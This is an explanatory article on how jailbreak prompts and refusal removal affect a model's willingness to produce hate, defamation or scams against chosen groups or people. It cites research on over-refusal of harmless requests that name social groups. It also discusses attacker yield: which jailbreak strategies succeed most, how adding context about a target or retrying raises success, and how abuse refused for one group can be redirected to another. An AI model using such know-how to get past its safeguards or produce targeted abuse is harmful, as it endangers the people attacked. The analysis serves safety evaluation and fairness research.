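# Whether jailbroken language models can produce harmful content aimed at a chosen target

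## What a jailbreak removes and what counts as a target

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what should follow its input. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as requests to write abuse about a religious minority, falsely accuse a named person or help with fraud. A jailbreak is any method that makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have documented many jailbreaks, and models with safety training remain vulnerable to them. Whether jailbreaks help someone harm a chosen group or person is a separate question, because removing refusals does not determine whom the text attacks, who will read it or what it says about the victim.

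### How safety training produces refusals

Developers train a model to refuse requests after it has learned to produce text, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to produce replies like those in a set of example requests and replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally used these stages to teach models to comply fully with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones outright.

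Whether a model refuses can depend on the request's wording. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the same technical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge at a distance. The model answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the wording was blunter. Jailbreak prompts deliberately exploit much the same weakness.

OpenAI changed the method for GPT-5 in 2025. The new reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer receives no reward however helpful it is. The model can answer in full, give a general answer without operational detail, or decline and suggest alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research with the same aim. Counting refusals is now an unreliable way to measure safety, since a model with this training can answer a borderline request without doing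 harm.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) distinguishes a model's training from external safeguards, which are separate models that screen its inputs or outputs. These filters can still block harmful content after a jailbreak has defeated the training.

### Jailbreak prompts and refusal removal

A jailbreak prompt changes the wording of the input and leaves the model unchanged, so the attacker needs only a chat window. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave 264 harmful requests to eight models that anyone can download, first plainly and then inside known jailbreak prompts, and used automated judges to mark the answers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. Role-play and ready-made templates worked best, at 35.7 per cent, while encodings, direct orders to drop the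 rules and small distortions of the text all stayed below 15 per cent.

Refusal removal changes the model itself. Someone who has the model's files alters its weights (the numbers set by training), or interferes with its internal activity as it runs, until it stops refusing. Doing this to the weights is often called abliteration. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, erased one pattern of activity, the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. Ordinary users can do this to a model they have downloaded, but not to one they reach through a closed commercial service. Afterwards, a plain request is often enough to get content the model would have refused to produce, and there is no company filter between the model and its user.

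How much refusal there is to lift varies a good deal by subject. In the MLCommons tests, plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe answers 1.56 per cent of the time, and jailbreak prompts raised that to 16.67. For defamation the rate went from 11.46 to 19.74. For hate it went from 17.71 to only 21.79, so most of the hateful output that jailbreaks could obtain was available to anyone who simply asked. The levels themselves are shaky. Maple and colleagues chose requests that at least two of twelve models had already answered unsafely, which pushes the plain rates up. Their judges also wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe answers in a human-labelled set of replies to jailbreak prompts. (A judge with that error rate everywhere could never return an overall figure as low as 18.65 per cent, so the errors must be rarer across the benchmark as a whole.)

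Neither kind of jailbreak specifies a victim. Maple and colleagues distinguish hazards, meaning kinds of harm, from attacks, meaning the mechanisms that get past a safeguard. They treat the two as independent, so that one mechanism works for every hazard. An attacker can use the same role-play template to request a racist leaflet or a forged confession, and names the victim in the request. The separation is even clearer with refusal removal, because the edit acts on refusal in general and whoever writes the next request chooses the victim.

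A model without refusals does not necessarily turn malicious of its own accord. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Its developers had removed refusals from the training examples and then rewarded the model for answering every query. On 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it scored 7 per cent for "misalignment", which the researchers define as showing malicious intent or promoting illegal or unethical acts. The bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. By contrast, models that the researchers had fine-tuned on deliberately wrong advice, about car maintenance for example, became broadly malicious.

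So the absence of refusal and a general tendency to harm people are different properties, and a model can have one without the other. The comparison is limited because some jailbreaks add hostility as well as removing refusal. A prompt that casts the model as a bigot does this, and further training on vicious text may add more than it removes. Even in those cases, the hostility comes from something the attacker supplied.

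### Three ways of aiming content

Content can attack a group, attack or deceive one person, or be tailored to an audience. Each requires different things from the attacker.

An attacker may need to give a jailbroken model only a group's name to get content attacking that group. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) traces the stereotypes and toxic language in model output largely to training text, which suggests that a model has already learned hostile material about many groups before anyone jailbreaks it.

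A single person is harder to target, at least when the purpose is deceit. Weidinger and colleagues describe personalised scam messages, and impersonation in which a model tuned on someone's past messages imitates that person to fool a relative or colleague. In 2021 they classed this as an anticipated risk that needed further analysis. A jailbreak does not provide those past messages. Writing a crude threat or insult, however, takes hardly any knowledge of the victim.

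Tailoring means fitting content to its readers. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of campaign messages optimised for individual voters before an election. The target is the person or group the content is meant to harm, and the audience is the people meant to read it. In a scam they are the same person. If a leaflet written for anxious parents blames immigrants for crime, the target is immigrants and the audience is the parents, so to tailor it the attacker needs to know something about the parents.

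Developers' rules make similar distinctions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists OpenAI's rules for its models, with separate entries for hateful content directed at protected groups, abuse, violations of privacy and the targeted manipulation of political views. How a model handles one of these is therefore weak evidence of how it handles the others.

The line between a group and a person can be unclear, because groups consist of people. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for hate-speech detectors, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for being part of that group. Protected groups share a characteristic such as race, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation. A threat against a woman over an unpaid debt does not fit this definition, because she is not being threatened for being a woman.

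*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) requires evidence that a message is tied to the target's membership in a protected group before it counts as hate speech. For example, a demand that somebody be locked up is threatening, but on its own it is not hate speech, even if the person belongs to a protected group. Adding a slur for that group makes it hate speech, because the slur ties the threat to membership. A stereotype or a mention of a group characteristic can also provide this link. If annotators can see the wider conversation, they may find the evidence there.

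Much else in the definition is open to choice. Khurana and colleagues point out that Belgian law treats language as a basis for protection and Dutch law does not, and that a definition may exclude attacks on a society's dominant group or count them only when they call for violence. Two research teams could therefore correctly apply different definitions to the same jailbroken output and disagree about how much of it attacks a group.

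Automated hate detectors also make mistakes. HateCheck includes examples of abuse that targets individuals, but not as members of a protected group, and the correct label for these is "non-hateful". Two detectors built on the language model BERT labelled 27.7 and 55.4 per cent of them correctly. Newer detectors may well do better, but a study that used detectors like these to count hate in a model's output would record a lot of personal abuse as attacks on groups.

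### Refusal, partial refusal and compliance

Khorramrouz and Levy sort answers to harmful requests into three classes. A refusal explicitly declines and does not carry out the instruction. Compliance means that the text completely fulfils the request. A partial refusal carries out the instruction but attaches a disclaimer, an ethical comment or some element of refusal. If C, P and R are the numbers of compliant answers, partial refusals and refusals, then

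compliance rate = C / (C + P + R)

A compliance rate that leaves out partial refusals can understate how much an attacker obtains. Suppose 100 requests produce 60 refusals, 25 partial refusals and 15 compliant answers. The compliance rate is 15 per cent, but 40 of the answers contain material that the attacker asked for, and the attacker can delete a disclaimer in seconds.

The defence rate looks from the other side and counts only jailbreak attempts:

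defence rate = attempts that end in a safe answer / all attempts

*TERM* (2026) uses this measure, with a language model judging whether each answer blocked the harmful objective. Many studies instead report the attack success rate, which is 1 minus the defence rate if both count single attempts. Some count a request as a success when any of several attempts works, which can raise the rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. A defence that holds 99 times in 100 has about a 60 per cent chance of failing at least once in 90 such attempts.

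An answer can count as a refusal and still be unsafe. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports refusal and safety rates separately for plain harmful requests. The model Pangu-Embedded-7B, in its reasoning mode, refused 86.2 per cent of the time but gave safe answers only 75.0 per cent of the time, so at least 11 per cent of its answers must have counted as both refusals and unsafe.

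A refusal is not reliable evidence that a request was harmful. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models often declined to rewrite hateful posts in clean language, a harmless task. Mixtral refused 32.5 per cent of the time on the collection of posts with the most names of social groups. The names themselves probably set off the refusals, and if so, part of what a jailbreak removes is over-caution.

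### Why an answer may be neither harmful nor specific

The crudest way to score a jailbreak is to count every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which can greatly overstate how often the jailbreak works. Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation-based attack on three small models, with 50 requests each. The attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when scored by the absence of refusal phrases, but in only 4 according to a stricter judge. When the researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. One request with a clear personal target was for a letter of false accusations to somebody's employer, and the model returned a garbled restatement of the request. The scoring methods did not always disagree in the same direction, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim to know which was right in each case,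 but there is little doubt that the 31 translations were failures. Labelled collections of jailbroken text also measure this gap between not refusing and producing harmful content, specifically for hate.

Some answers attempt the task but do it poorly. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then jailbroke them to see whether their answers were still correct. Accuracy fell by as much as 92 per cent. It is unclear how far this applies to targeted abuse. An insult has no correct answer, so its quality may drop little. A scam that has to keep a false identity consistent over several messages seems more likely to suffer.

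For hate and defamation, the text itself is the harm, so Maple and colleagues can give complete, reusable hateful rhetoric their top mark for enabling harm even if it contains no instructions. They also count an answer as a violation if it fulfils a hazardous request as though it were routine. That rule is defensible for a safety test, but it makes "the model complied" and "the answer was harmful" nearly the same by definition, and a high score under it does not show that the text would be useful against anyone.

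A text is specific to a chosen target to the extent that it would work less well with another name put in. StrongREJECT, the scoring scheme behind Nguyen and colleagues' stricter judge, uses "specific" differently. Its formula is (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8, where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. Because s rates the text as an answer to the request, a text can score well even if nothing in it is particular to the victim. For example, three fluent paragraphs that call a nationality lazy, dishonest and dangerous would be detailed, convincing and hateful, but would fit most other nationalities if the name were replaced. They could still hurt the people they name, but the model would have given the attacker only volume and fluency, and the only thing in the text about the target would be the name the attacker typed.

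## How equal treatment of groups helps or hinders an attacker

A model can treat nationalities equally by refusing to insult any of them, or by insulting all of them in the same three paragraphs with only the name changed. Whether equal treatment protects anyone therefore depends on which part of the model's behavior is equal and on what the attacker wants.

### Three kinds of uniformity

A model shows *equal compliance* if it fulfils the same share of requests whichever group they name. This is hard to measure because the scoring has to work equally well for every group. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, point out that lists of explicit terms miss coded insults. If a judge misses the coded insults for one group, it will undercount harmful answers about that group, and the model will look safer than it is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026),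 in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates have similar problems, because the rates either measure different things or measure the intended thing badly.

*Interchangeable text* is much the same whichever group the request names, so it has low specificity. Equal compliance does not imply interchangeable text, because a model could answer requests about every group equally often and still use different stereotypes for each.

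*Even choice* concerns requests that let the model choose the group. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the group that best fits a description, such as a prisoner likely to reoffend. They count a model as perfectly fair if it picks every group equally often. One measure of unevenness is the largest difference between any two groups' selection rates, which is 30 percentage points if a model picks four groups 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. Many tests also count a model as fair if it refuses to answer. Himelstein and colleagues cite a widely used bias test on which GPT-4 refused 98 per cent of the time. Such a result does not show that the model lacks preferences, which can reappear once its tendency to refuse is removed.

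### What four attackers want from a model

The table shows how these properties relate to four attacker goals. The attacker in the last row asks the model only for ordinary tasks, such as summarising a CV, and never for abuse.

| Attacker's goal | Equal compliance | Interchangeable text | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm a named group | Helps at a high rate, hinders at a low one | Hinders, unless crude abuse is enough | Irrelevant |
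| Harm a named person | Mostly irrelevant | Hinders deceit, hardly affects crude threats | Irrelevant |
| Produce abuse in bulk against anyone | Helps a little at a high rate, hinders at a low one | Helps | Helps slightly |
| Make a system disfavour a group without being told to | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders |

Someone who wants to harm a particular group needs the model to comply with requests about that group, and its responses about other groups matter only indirectly. Whether the model would pick all groups equally often is irrelevant, because the attacker has already named the target. Text that would fit any group hinders an attacker who wants content that draws on the target's history or circumstances, but not one who only wants a string of insults.

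If a request aimed at a named person doesn't mention a group, equal compliance across groups doesn't affect it. It might matter if the request gives the victim's religion and the model refuses more often for some religions than others. Effort is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, which take almost the same effort however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take work for each victim. To justify that work, a targeted attacker has to find victims worth much more than average, and so ignores nearly everyone.

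*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models could remove this trade-off between depth and breadth, because a model can read each victim's files and adapt the attack. In one test, a model searched emails from the energy company Enron without human help and found material fit for blackmail, including an executive's affair with a colleague. That attack depends on private data and on output that differs from victim to victim, so a model that writes the same thing about everybody would be useless for it. However, both works are about crime for profit. A person with a grudge against a former colleague has already picked the victim and may not care how long the attack takes.

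Bulk abuse, by contrast, benefits from interchangeable text. Carlini and colleagues model the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of preparing it. Using one text for everyone keeps preparation cheap, though it also makes the model nearly redundant, because the attacker could swap the names with a word processor. They also observe that if the model's mistakes cause 1 or 10 per cent of attempts to fail, the attacker loses only about that share of the takings. Refusals for a few groups should matter just as little, because the attacker can abuse other groups. If the model chooses evenly among groups, that helps slightly too, because the attacker can leave out the group's name and still spread the abuse around.

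The remaining goal is to make a system disfavour a group across many outputs. Rauh and colleagues call harm that appears only across many outputs distributional harm, as distinct from instance harm, where a single output is harmful by itself. For example, calling one doctor "he" harms nobody, but a model that nearly always makes doctors male may do harm in aggregate. An attacker who wants this kind of harm benefits from unequal treatment and has to create it. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) showed that tampering with training data could make a medical chatbot refuse health questions from one ethnic group, or a CV-screening system reject graduates of one university. This is the only attacker against whom all three kinds of uniformity protect people regardless of how often the model complies with harmful requests.

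### An invented example

A simple formula discounts the compliance rate for answers that are harmless or have little to do with the target:

usable share = compliance rate × harmful share × specific share

The harmful share is the fraction of compliant answers that are harmful. The specific share is the fraction of those harmful answers that depend on their target. Because each share is conditional on the one before it, multiplying three rates measured separately over all requests would give the wrong result.

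The first two factors follow the reasoning behind the StrongREJECT score, introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), that a model gives a useful answer only if it does not refuse and is able to provide one. The last factor adds dependence on the target, which the score leaves out.

Suppose that a jailbroken model complies with 90 per cent of requests for abuse, whichever group they name. Of the compliant answers 60 per cent are harmful, and of the harmful ones 20 per cent are specific. All these numbers are invented. For every group,

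0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108

so 100 requests produce about 11 usable texts. Now suppose that the model complies only 20 per cent of the time for one group, with the other shares unchanged. For that group,

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.024

Finally, go back to 90 per cent compliance and let the attacker add background about the target, which raises the specific share to 70 per cent:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378

On average, the attacker needs about 9 requests to get one usable text in the equal case, 42 for the better-protected group, and fewer than 3 with added context. A better jailbreak would hardly help in the equal case, since perfect compliance raises the yield only from 0.108 to 0.12 usable texts per request. Added context could also undo most of the extra protection. If it raises the specific share to 70 per cent for the better-protected group too, that group's yield becomes 0.084, not far below the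 other groups' 0.108 without added context.

This arithmetic changes one share and holds the others fixed, but in real models the shares may change together. Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, as Souly and colleagues also found, so a method that raises compliance may lower the harmful share. Added context could trigger refusals or make a request look innocent. In the example, compliance would have to fall from 90 to about 26 per cent before the extra context stopped helping the attacker.

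The formula also gives the yield of a single attempt, but attackers can try again. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, an older model. By their stricter judge, none of the requests succeeded when tried once, but half succeeded at least once when tried 100 times. A low compliance rate may therefore do little more than delay an attacker who needs only one text.

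The last factor does not apply when generic abuse is enough for the attacker's goal. The invented yields are then 0.54 for most groups and 0.12 for the better-protected one, and context about the target does not help.

### Whether uniformity protects groups

The best argument that equal treatment hinders an attacker comes from Khorramrouz and Levy, who hold that safeguards are effective only if they perform equally for every group. They took abusive text that Llama 3.1 70B had written about one group and asked the model to redirect it at a group the model had refused to attack. Two annotators checked 500 of these attempts and judged about 90 per cent successful on average. If that holds for other models, a firm refusal to attack one group gives that group little protection while the model will still attack another, and every group's protection falls towards that of the least protected group.

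The loophole probably works best for generic abuse, because a text that depends heavily on its original target needs more than a new name. The model did adjust the context, but some of the rewritten texts were milder than the originals, and the annotators tended to disagree about those. Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure severity, so it is hard to know how much the rewriting weakens the abuse.

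By their argument, equal treatment is necessary for protection but not sufficient. Equal compliance closes the loophole if the rate is low for every group, but if the rate is 90 per cent for every group, an attacker can usually succeed without the loophole.

A more pessimistic claim is that equal treatment merely leaves the choice of target to the attacker. This is roughly right for a jailbroken model with a high and equal compliance rate, since the attacker can target any group by naming it. An unequal model leaves the attacker the same choice, but some groups take more requests to target than others (42 against 9 in the invented example). That difference redirects only attackers who do not much mind whom they hurt. Somebody who hates one religion is unlikely to switch to another because the model refuses less often.

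The same text can do more harm to one group than to another. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) compare two men at a lawyer's office, one carrying a new briefcase and one using a wheelchair. They argue that assuming the wheelchair user could not follow the discussion is worse than assuming it of the other man, because it repeats a stereotype. They present this as a value judgement that others may contest. If they are right, a model that produces interchangeable text about different groups at equal rates still does unequal damage, and an attacker who picks a heavily stereotyped group does more harm with the same words.

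Of 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 treat differences between groups as something to eliminate, so they would not detect a model that ignores a relevant difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models fall back on treating groups identically because that rule is easier to apply, even when they can recognise a relevant difference. They had ten models decide whether group membership mattered before answering each question. Across four sets of questions, this method scored best of the five they compared in 28 of 40 cases. A language model that grades the harm in jailbroken text may well need the same prompting. Without it, the model could rate two texts as equally harmful because only the group named in them differs.

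### Equal protection and equal vulnerability

Equal treatment means that a model protects every group to the same degree, but what an attacker can get out of the model depends on how strong that protection is. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes how methods for making software fair often close a gap by making the better-served groups worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. An extreme example is abolishing public housing, which leaves everyone equally without it. Someone who values only equality would have to count that as an improvement in at least one respect, but most people would want to know who had gained from it.

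Under jailbreak attacks, a small gap between groups can mean that the model protects all of them or none of them. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, call the second case "artificial parity". They found it in the smallest Qwen model they tested, which had a defence rate of 2 per cent and almost no variation between groups. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports uneven protection in DeepSeek-R1-7B, but that model's highest rate of harmful compliance for any group was 0.59 per cent, so every group should be safer with it than with the Qwen model.

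A related problem appeared earlier in research on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories rather than write text. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) proposed that a classifier should be equally hard to fool for every subgroup. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) then found that training a classifier to be equally accurate across groups could make it easier to attack. This result does not carry over directly, because the groups are the people being classified, not targets of abuse. It is still a reason not to assume that fairness and resistance to attack improve together.

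Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. For jailbreaks, a developer might require a defence rate of at least 95 per cent for each group. A model that scores 96 for some groups and 99 for others would pass despite the gap. One that scores 2 for every group would fail, and so would one that averages 97 but drops to 80 for a single group. The developer would also have to specify a number of attempts, since the chance of at least one failure grows with each attempt.

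A developer could also meet a minimum defence rate by making the model refuse almost anything that names a group. That would add to the over-caution about group names, which *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* also found with harmless prompts. The minimum therefore needs to be paired with a limit on how often the model refuses harmless requests, also set for each group.

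## Experiments that change only the group named in the request

A developer who sets a minimum defence rate for every group needs a fair way to measure each group's rate. In a swapped-target test, researchers write a harmful request with a blank for the group's name. They fill the blank with one group after another, send every version to the same model and compare how often it refuses. Because the rest of the request stays the same, a difference in refusals must come from the name, from chance or from mistakes in the scoring.

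Reusing the same requests makes the comparison between groups much more precise. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 requests when they name one nationality and 70 when they name another. It might refuse 68 of them for both, 22 only for the first nationality and 2 only for the second, and answer the other 8 for both. The name changed the outcome in 24 requests, and a split of 22 to 2 is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two nationalities had appeared in unrelated requests, the same 20-point gap might only mean that one set of requests was more harmful.

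A swapped-target test can only use requests that make sense for any group, which rules out the conspiracy theories, slurs and historical accusations that belong to just one. It can show how readily a model complies with requests naming each group, the first factor in the yield formula, but it leaves out the requests most likely to produce text specific to a target.

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), which tested requests to alter photographs of people, found that Gemini's refusals were more consistent across repeated runs than GPT's. An experiment that sends each prompt only once needs many prompts to average out the randomness.

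*Latent Jailbreak* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the test, hid a request for a hateful sentence inside an ordinary task such as translation. It combined 13 templates with 16 words for protected groups, in two word orders, and collected 30 answers to each of the 416 prompts from three models, including the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The amount of harmful output varied between groups in all three models, and ChatGPT's rate differed even between "gay people" and "gay men". But with 30 answers per prompt, two wordings with the same true rate near 50 per cent could easily differ by 20 points by chance. Changing one adjective in the hidden request lowered ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers from 57 to 1 per cent, which is a good reason to hold everything except the group's name fixed.

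### Plain requests naming 41 groups

Khorramrouz and Levy ran the test on a much larger scale. They started with WildGuardMix, a mostly machine-written collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and kept 800 harmful requests that could apply to anyone. They made a version of each request for each of 41 groups: 21 nationalities, ten religions, five genders and five sexual orientations. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Because they favoured short requests, the results mostly show how models respond without an elaborate jailbreak.

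The models refused most often when the request named transgender men or women, Jews, Muslims or Mexicans. They refused least for men, women, Taoists, Americans, Canadians and French people. Every model complied more often for heterosexuals than for any other sexual orientation, although the orientation that drew the most refusals differed between models. Refusal rates for other nationalities varied more between models. GPT-4o refused unusually often for Chinese people and Iranians, Llama for Ethiopians and Congolese people, and Gemini for Ethiopians, Turks and Indians. Broadly, safety training gave marginalised groups more protection than dominant ones, whereas earlier research had mostly found models biased against marginalised groups.

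Khorramrouz and Levy show with chi-square tests that chance would almost never produce such differences. With thousands of prompts, however, even a trivial difference can pass that test. Cramér's V is a better guide to size, because it runs from 0, when the name makes no difference, to 1, when it decides everything. For n prompts and three classes of answer,

V = √(χ² / 2n)

The published chi-square values imply a Cramér's V of about 0.33 for gender in Llama, 0.23 for nationality in Llama and 0.17 for nationality in GPT-4o. The named group clearly matters, but the rest of the request often determines the outcome. The published counts imply that GPT-4o refused 430 of the 800 requests whichever of the 21 nationalities they named.

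Gender in GPT-4o is the one exception, with no significant difference between groups. The paper gives the p-value as 0.087 in its text and 0.209 in a table. The second figure matches the reported chi-square value, and both p-values are above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The likely reason is that GPT-4o refused 644 of the 800 requests whichever of the five genders they named, compared with 301 for Llama, which left few requests on which a difference could appear. A test that accounted for the matching between prompts might still find a difference, since an ordinary chi-square test treats the prompts as unrelated.

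Khorramrouz and Levy tested Gemini twice, once with its adjustable safety filter off and once with the filter set to block only high-risk content. The overall mix of refusals and answers hardly changed, but the chi-square values for gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation all roughly doubled. Since the number of prompts was the same, this means the groups were treated more unequally with the filter on. They do not discuss this odd result, and they ran each experiment only once, so the test should be repeated before the change is attributed to the filter.

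#### Combined identities

People belong to several groups at once, and an attacker can choose which to mention. Khorramrouz and Levy took the groups that drew the most and fewest refusals, built 24 combinations from them, such as Mexican men, and put each into 400 of the templates. When both identities were highly protected, GPT-4o and Llama usually refused at a rate between the rates for each identity alone. When only one was highly protected, the refusal rate differed significantly from the dominant group's but not from the marginalised group's.

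Refusal rates for combined identities depended on gender. Adding a transgender identity to a less protected nationality or religion often raised refusals considerably, and GPT-4o sometimes refused requests about the combination more often than requests about transgender people alone. When both identities were lightly protected, the combined refusal rate was near the lower of the two separate rates for combinations with men and near the higher for those with women. An attacker therefore probably gains little by adding a second, less protected identity, at least if the request still names the first.

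#### Scoring the answers

The refusal rates in this study are more trustworthy than the compliance rates. A keyword filter first identified about 72 per cent of the answers as refusals, and each model then sorted its own remaining answers into refusals, partial refusals and compliance. Two people checked 500 of the labels. The automatic labels scored about 98 per cent for refusals on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong labels and missed cases, but only about 55 per cent for compliance and for partial refusal. Most of the confusion was between those two classes, and the models often labelled full compliance as partial refusal. The human annotators themselves agreed on fewer than half of the partial refusals.

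Counting partial refusals together with compliant answers avoids this problem. In the checked sample, 9.6 per cent of answers were partial refusals and 3.8 per cent were compliant, so counting only full compliance would miss more than two thirds of the answers that carried out the request.

A judge may also make more mistakes about some groups than others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) applied the swapped-target method to language models that classify hate speech. In some sets of sentences that differed only in the group named, a classifier missed the hate against one group but detected it against the rest. Some of its explanations for the misses described the sentence as personal or not aimed at a group. Khorramrouz and Levy do not report their judges' accuracy for each group, so a small part of the gaps could come from the scoring.

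Even if the gap in refusal rates is real, it protects the favoured groups less than those rates suggest, because Llama would usually take abuse aimed at one group and redirect it at another that it had refused to attack.

### Jailbreak prompts aimed at 16 groups

Brito and colleagues asked a similar question about models under attack. Their benchmark, MiJaBench, contains 43,961 jailbreak prompts aimed at 16 minority groups, 13 in English and nine in Portuguese, with some overlap. A language model wrote each prompt by combining a hateful text from an existing collection, a story setting and one of four jailbreak strategies. The team collected 615,454 answers from 14 models: twelve open-weight models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three language models voted on whether each answer was safe, and the majority verdict matched human labels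 90.5 per cent of the time. The judges were not fully independent, because one was also among the 14 tested models and another had written the prompts.

Within a single model, defence rates for different groups were up to 42 percentage points apart. In the largest models, the defence rate for Black people was at least 15 points above each model's average. Attacks on people with physical disabilities succeeded more often, with defence rates 7 to 20 points below average. Defence rates were also high for Mexicans and low for Chinese people, although both groups are frequent targets of xenophobia. The table gives each group's difference from the mean defence rate, in percentage points, for groups that appear in both languages.

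| Group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.29 | +4.91 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.50 | +3.10 |
| Muslims | +4.89 | +2.11 |
| Jews | +1.24 | +4.38 |
| Native peoples | −2.10 | −1.13 |
| Women | −3.35 | +0.53 |
| Disabled people | −8.05 | −4.07 |

The order is similar in both languages, but most gaps are smaller in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that developers use mainly English text for safety training, so the models learn the priorities of American public debate and apply them less strongly in other languages.

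MiJaBench also attributes the gaps solely to the group, which is more than its design can show. Each group has its own set of about 2,000 hateful source texts, so the prompts differ in more than the group's name. If the texts about Black people are more blatant than those about disabled people, a model could refuse the first set more often without reacting to the name. The groups are also not cleanly separated, and one published prompt filed under Middle Eastern people came from a text about Muslims. The Portuguese texts come from a different collection, which could explain some of the difference between languages.

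Resampling the prompts showed that chance adds an uncertainty of at most about 2.5 points to each figure, far less than the larger gaps. It cannot correct for differences between the source texts. (The reported results of this check also contain a puzzle. For about 31 per cent of the English figures, the 95 per cent interval includes zero, so some resamples should have changed sign, yet the paper says that none did.)

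The strict test by Khorramrouz and Levy supports part of the ranking, as they also found strong protection for Muslims, Jews and Mexicans. Their results differ for Chinese people, at least with GPT-4o. More importantly, they tested neither race nor disability, so no strict swapped-target test supports the positions of Black people and disabled people at the top and bottom of MiJaBench's ranking. Weaker protection for disabled people is still plausible, but the size of the gap is much less certain than readers might assume from the 615,454 answers.

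#### Settings and strategies

Each MiJaBench prompt takes place in one of 21 kinds of setting, from history and mythology to offices and science fiction. The setting made almost no difference to the defence rate. This rules out only one alternative explanation for the failures, though Brito and colleagues take it as evidence that the target's identity causes them. It is also weak evidence about whether context helps an attacker, because a story about a futuristic city adds no information about the victim or the readers.

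The jailbreak strategy, by contrast, mattered a lot. The models resisted about 39 per cent of prompts that disguised the request through encodings, formats or other languages, and about 30 per cent of those that assigned the model a persona. They resisted 23 per cent when the prompt broke the task into reasoning steps, and only 7 per cent when it presented the hatred as an exercise in logic. This 32-point range is wider than most of the gaps between groups, so the choice of target group probably matters little to someone who finds the most effective strategy.

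### Artificial parity and model size

Brito and colleagues measure disparity by the standard deviation of the groups' defence rates, which is roughly how far a typical group lies from the average. In the Qwen 3 family, increasing model size from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the average defence rate from 2 to 16 per cent, but also raised disparity from 0.004 to 0.062. The larger model resisted 31 per cent of attacks on Black people but only 7 or 8 per cent of attacks on people with mental or physical disabilities. Disparity rose with size in the other families too, for example from 0.025 to nearly 0.095 in Google's Gemma 3.

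The smallest Qwen model's low disparity is artificial, because its defence rates are all close to zero and have little room to differ. With about 2,000 prompts per group and a true rate of 2 per cent for every group, chance alone would produce a disparity of about 0.003, and the measured 0.004 is barely above that. The low disparity does not show that the model would still treat groups alike after better safety training.

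Part of the rise in disparity is arithmetic, since defence rates could hardly differ between groups while the average was near zero. In larger models, the defence rate for disabled people rose by several points, while the rate for Black people rose much more. Brito and colleagues say that the extra capacity of larger models goes to prominent groups. That may be right, but a fairer test would compare a small and a large model with the same average defence rate.

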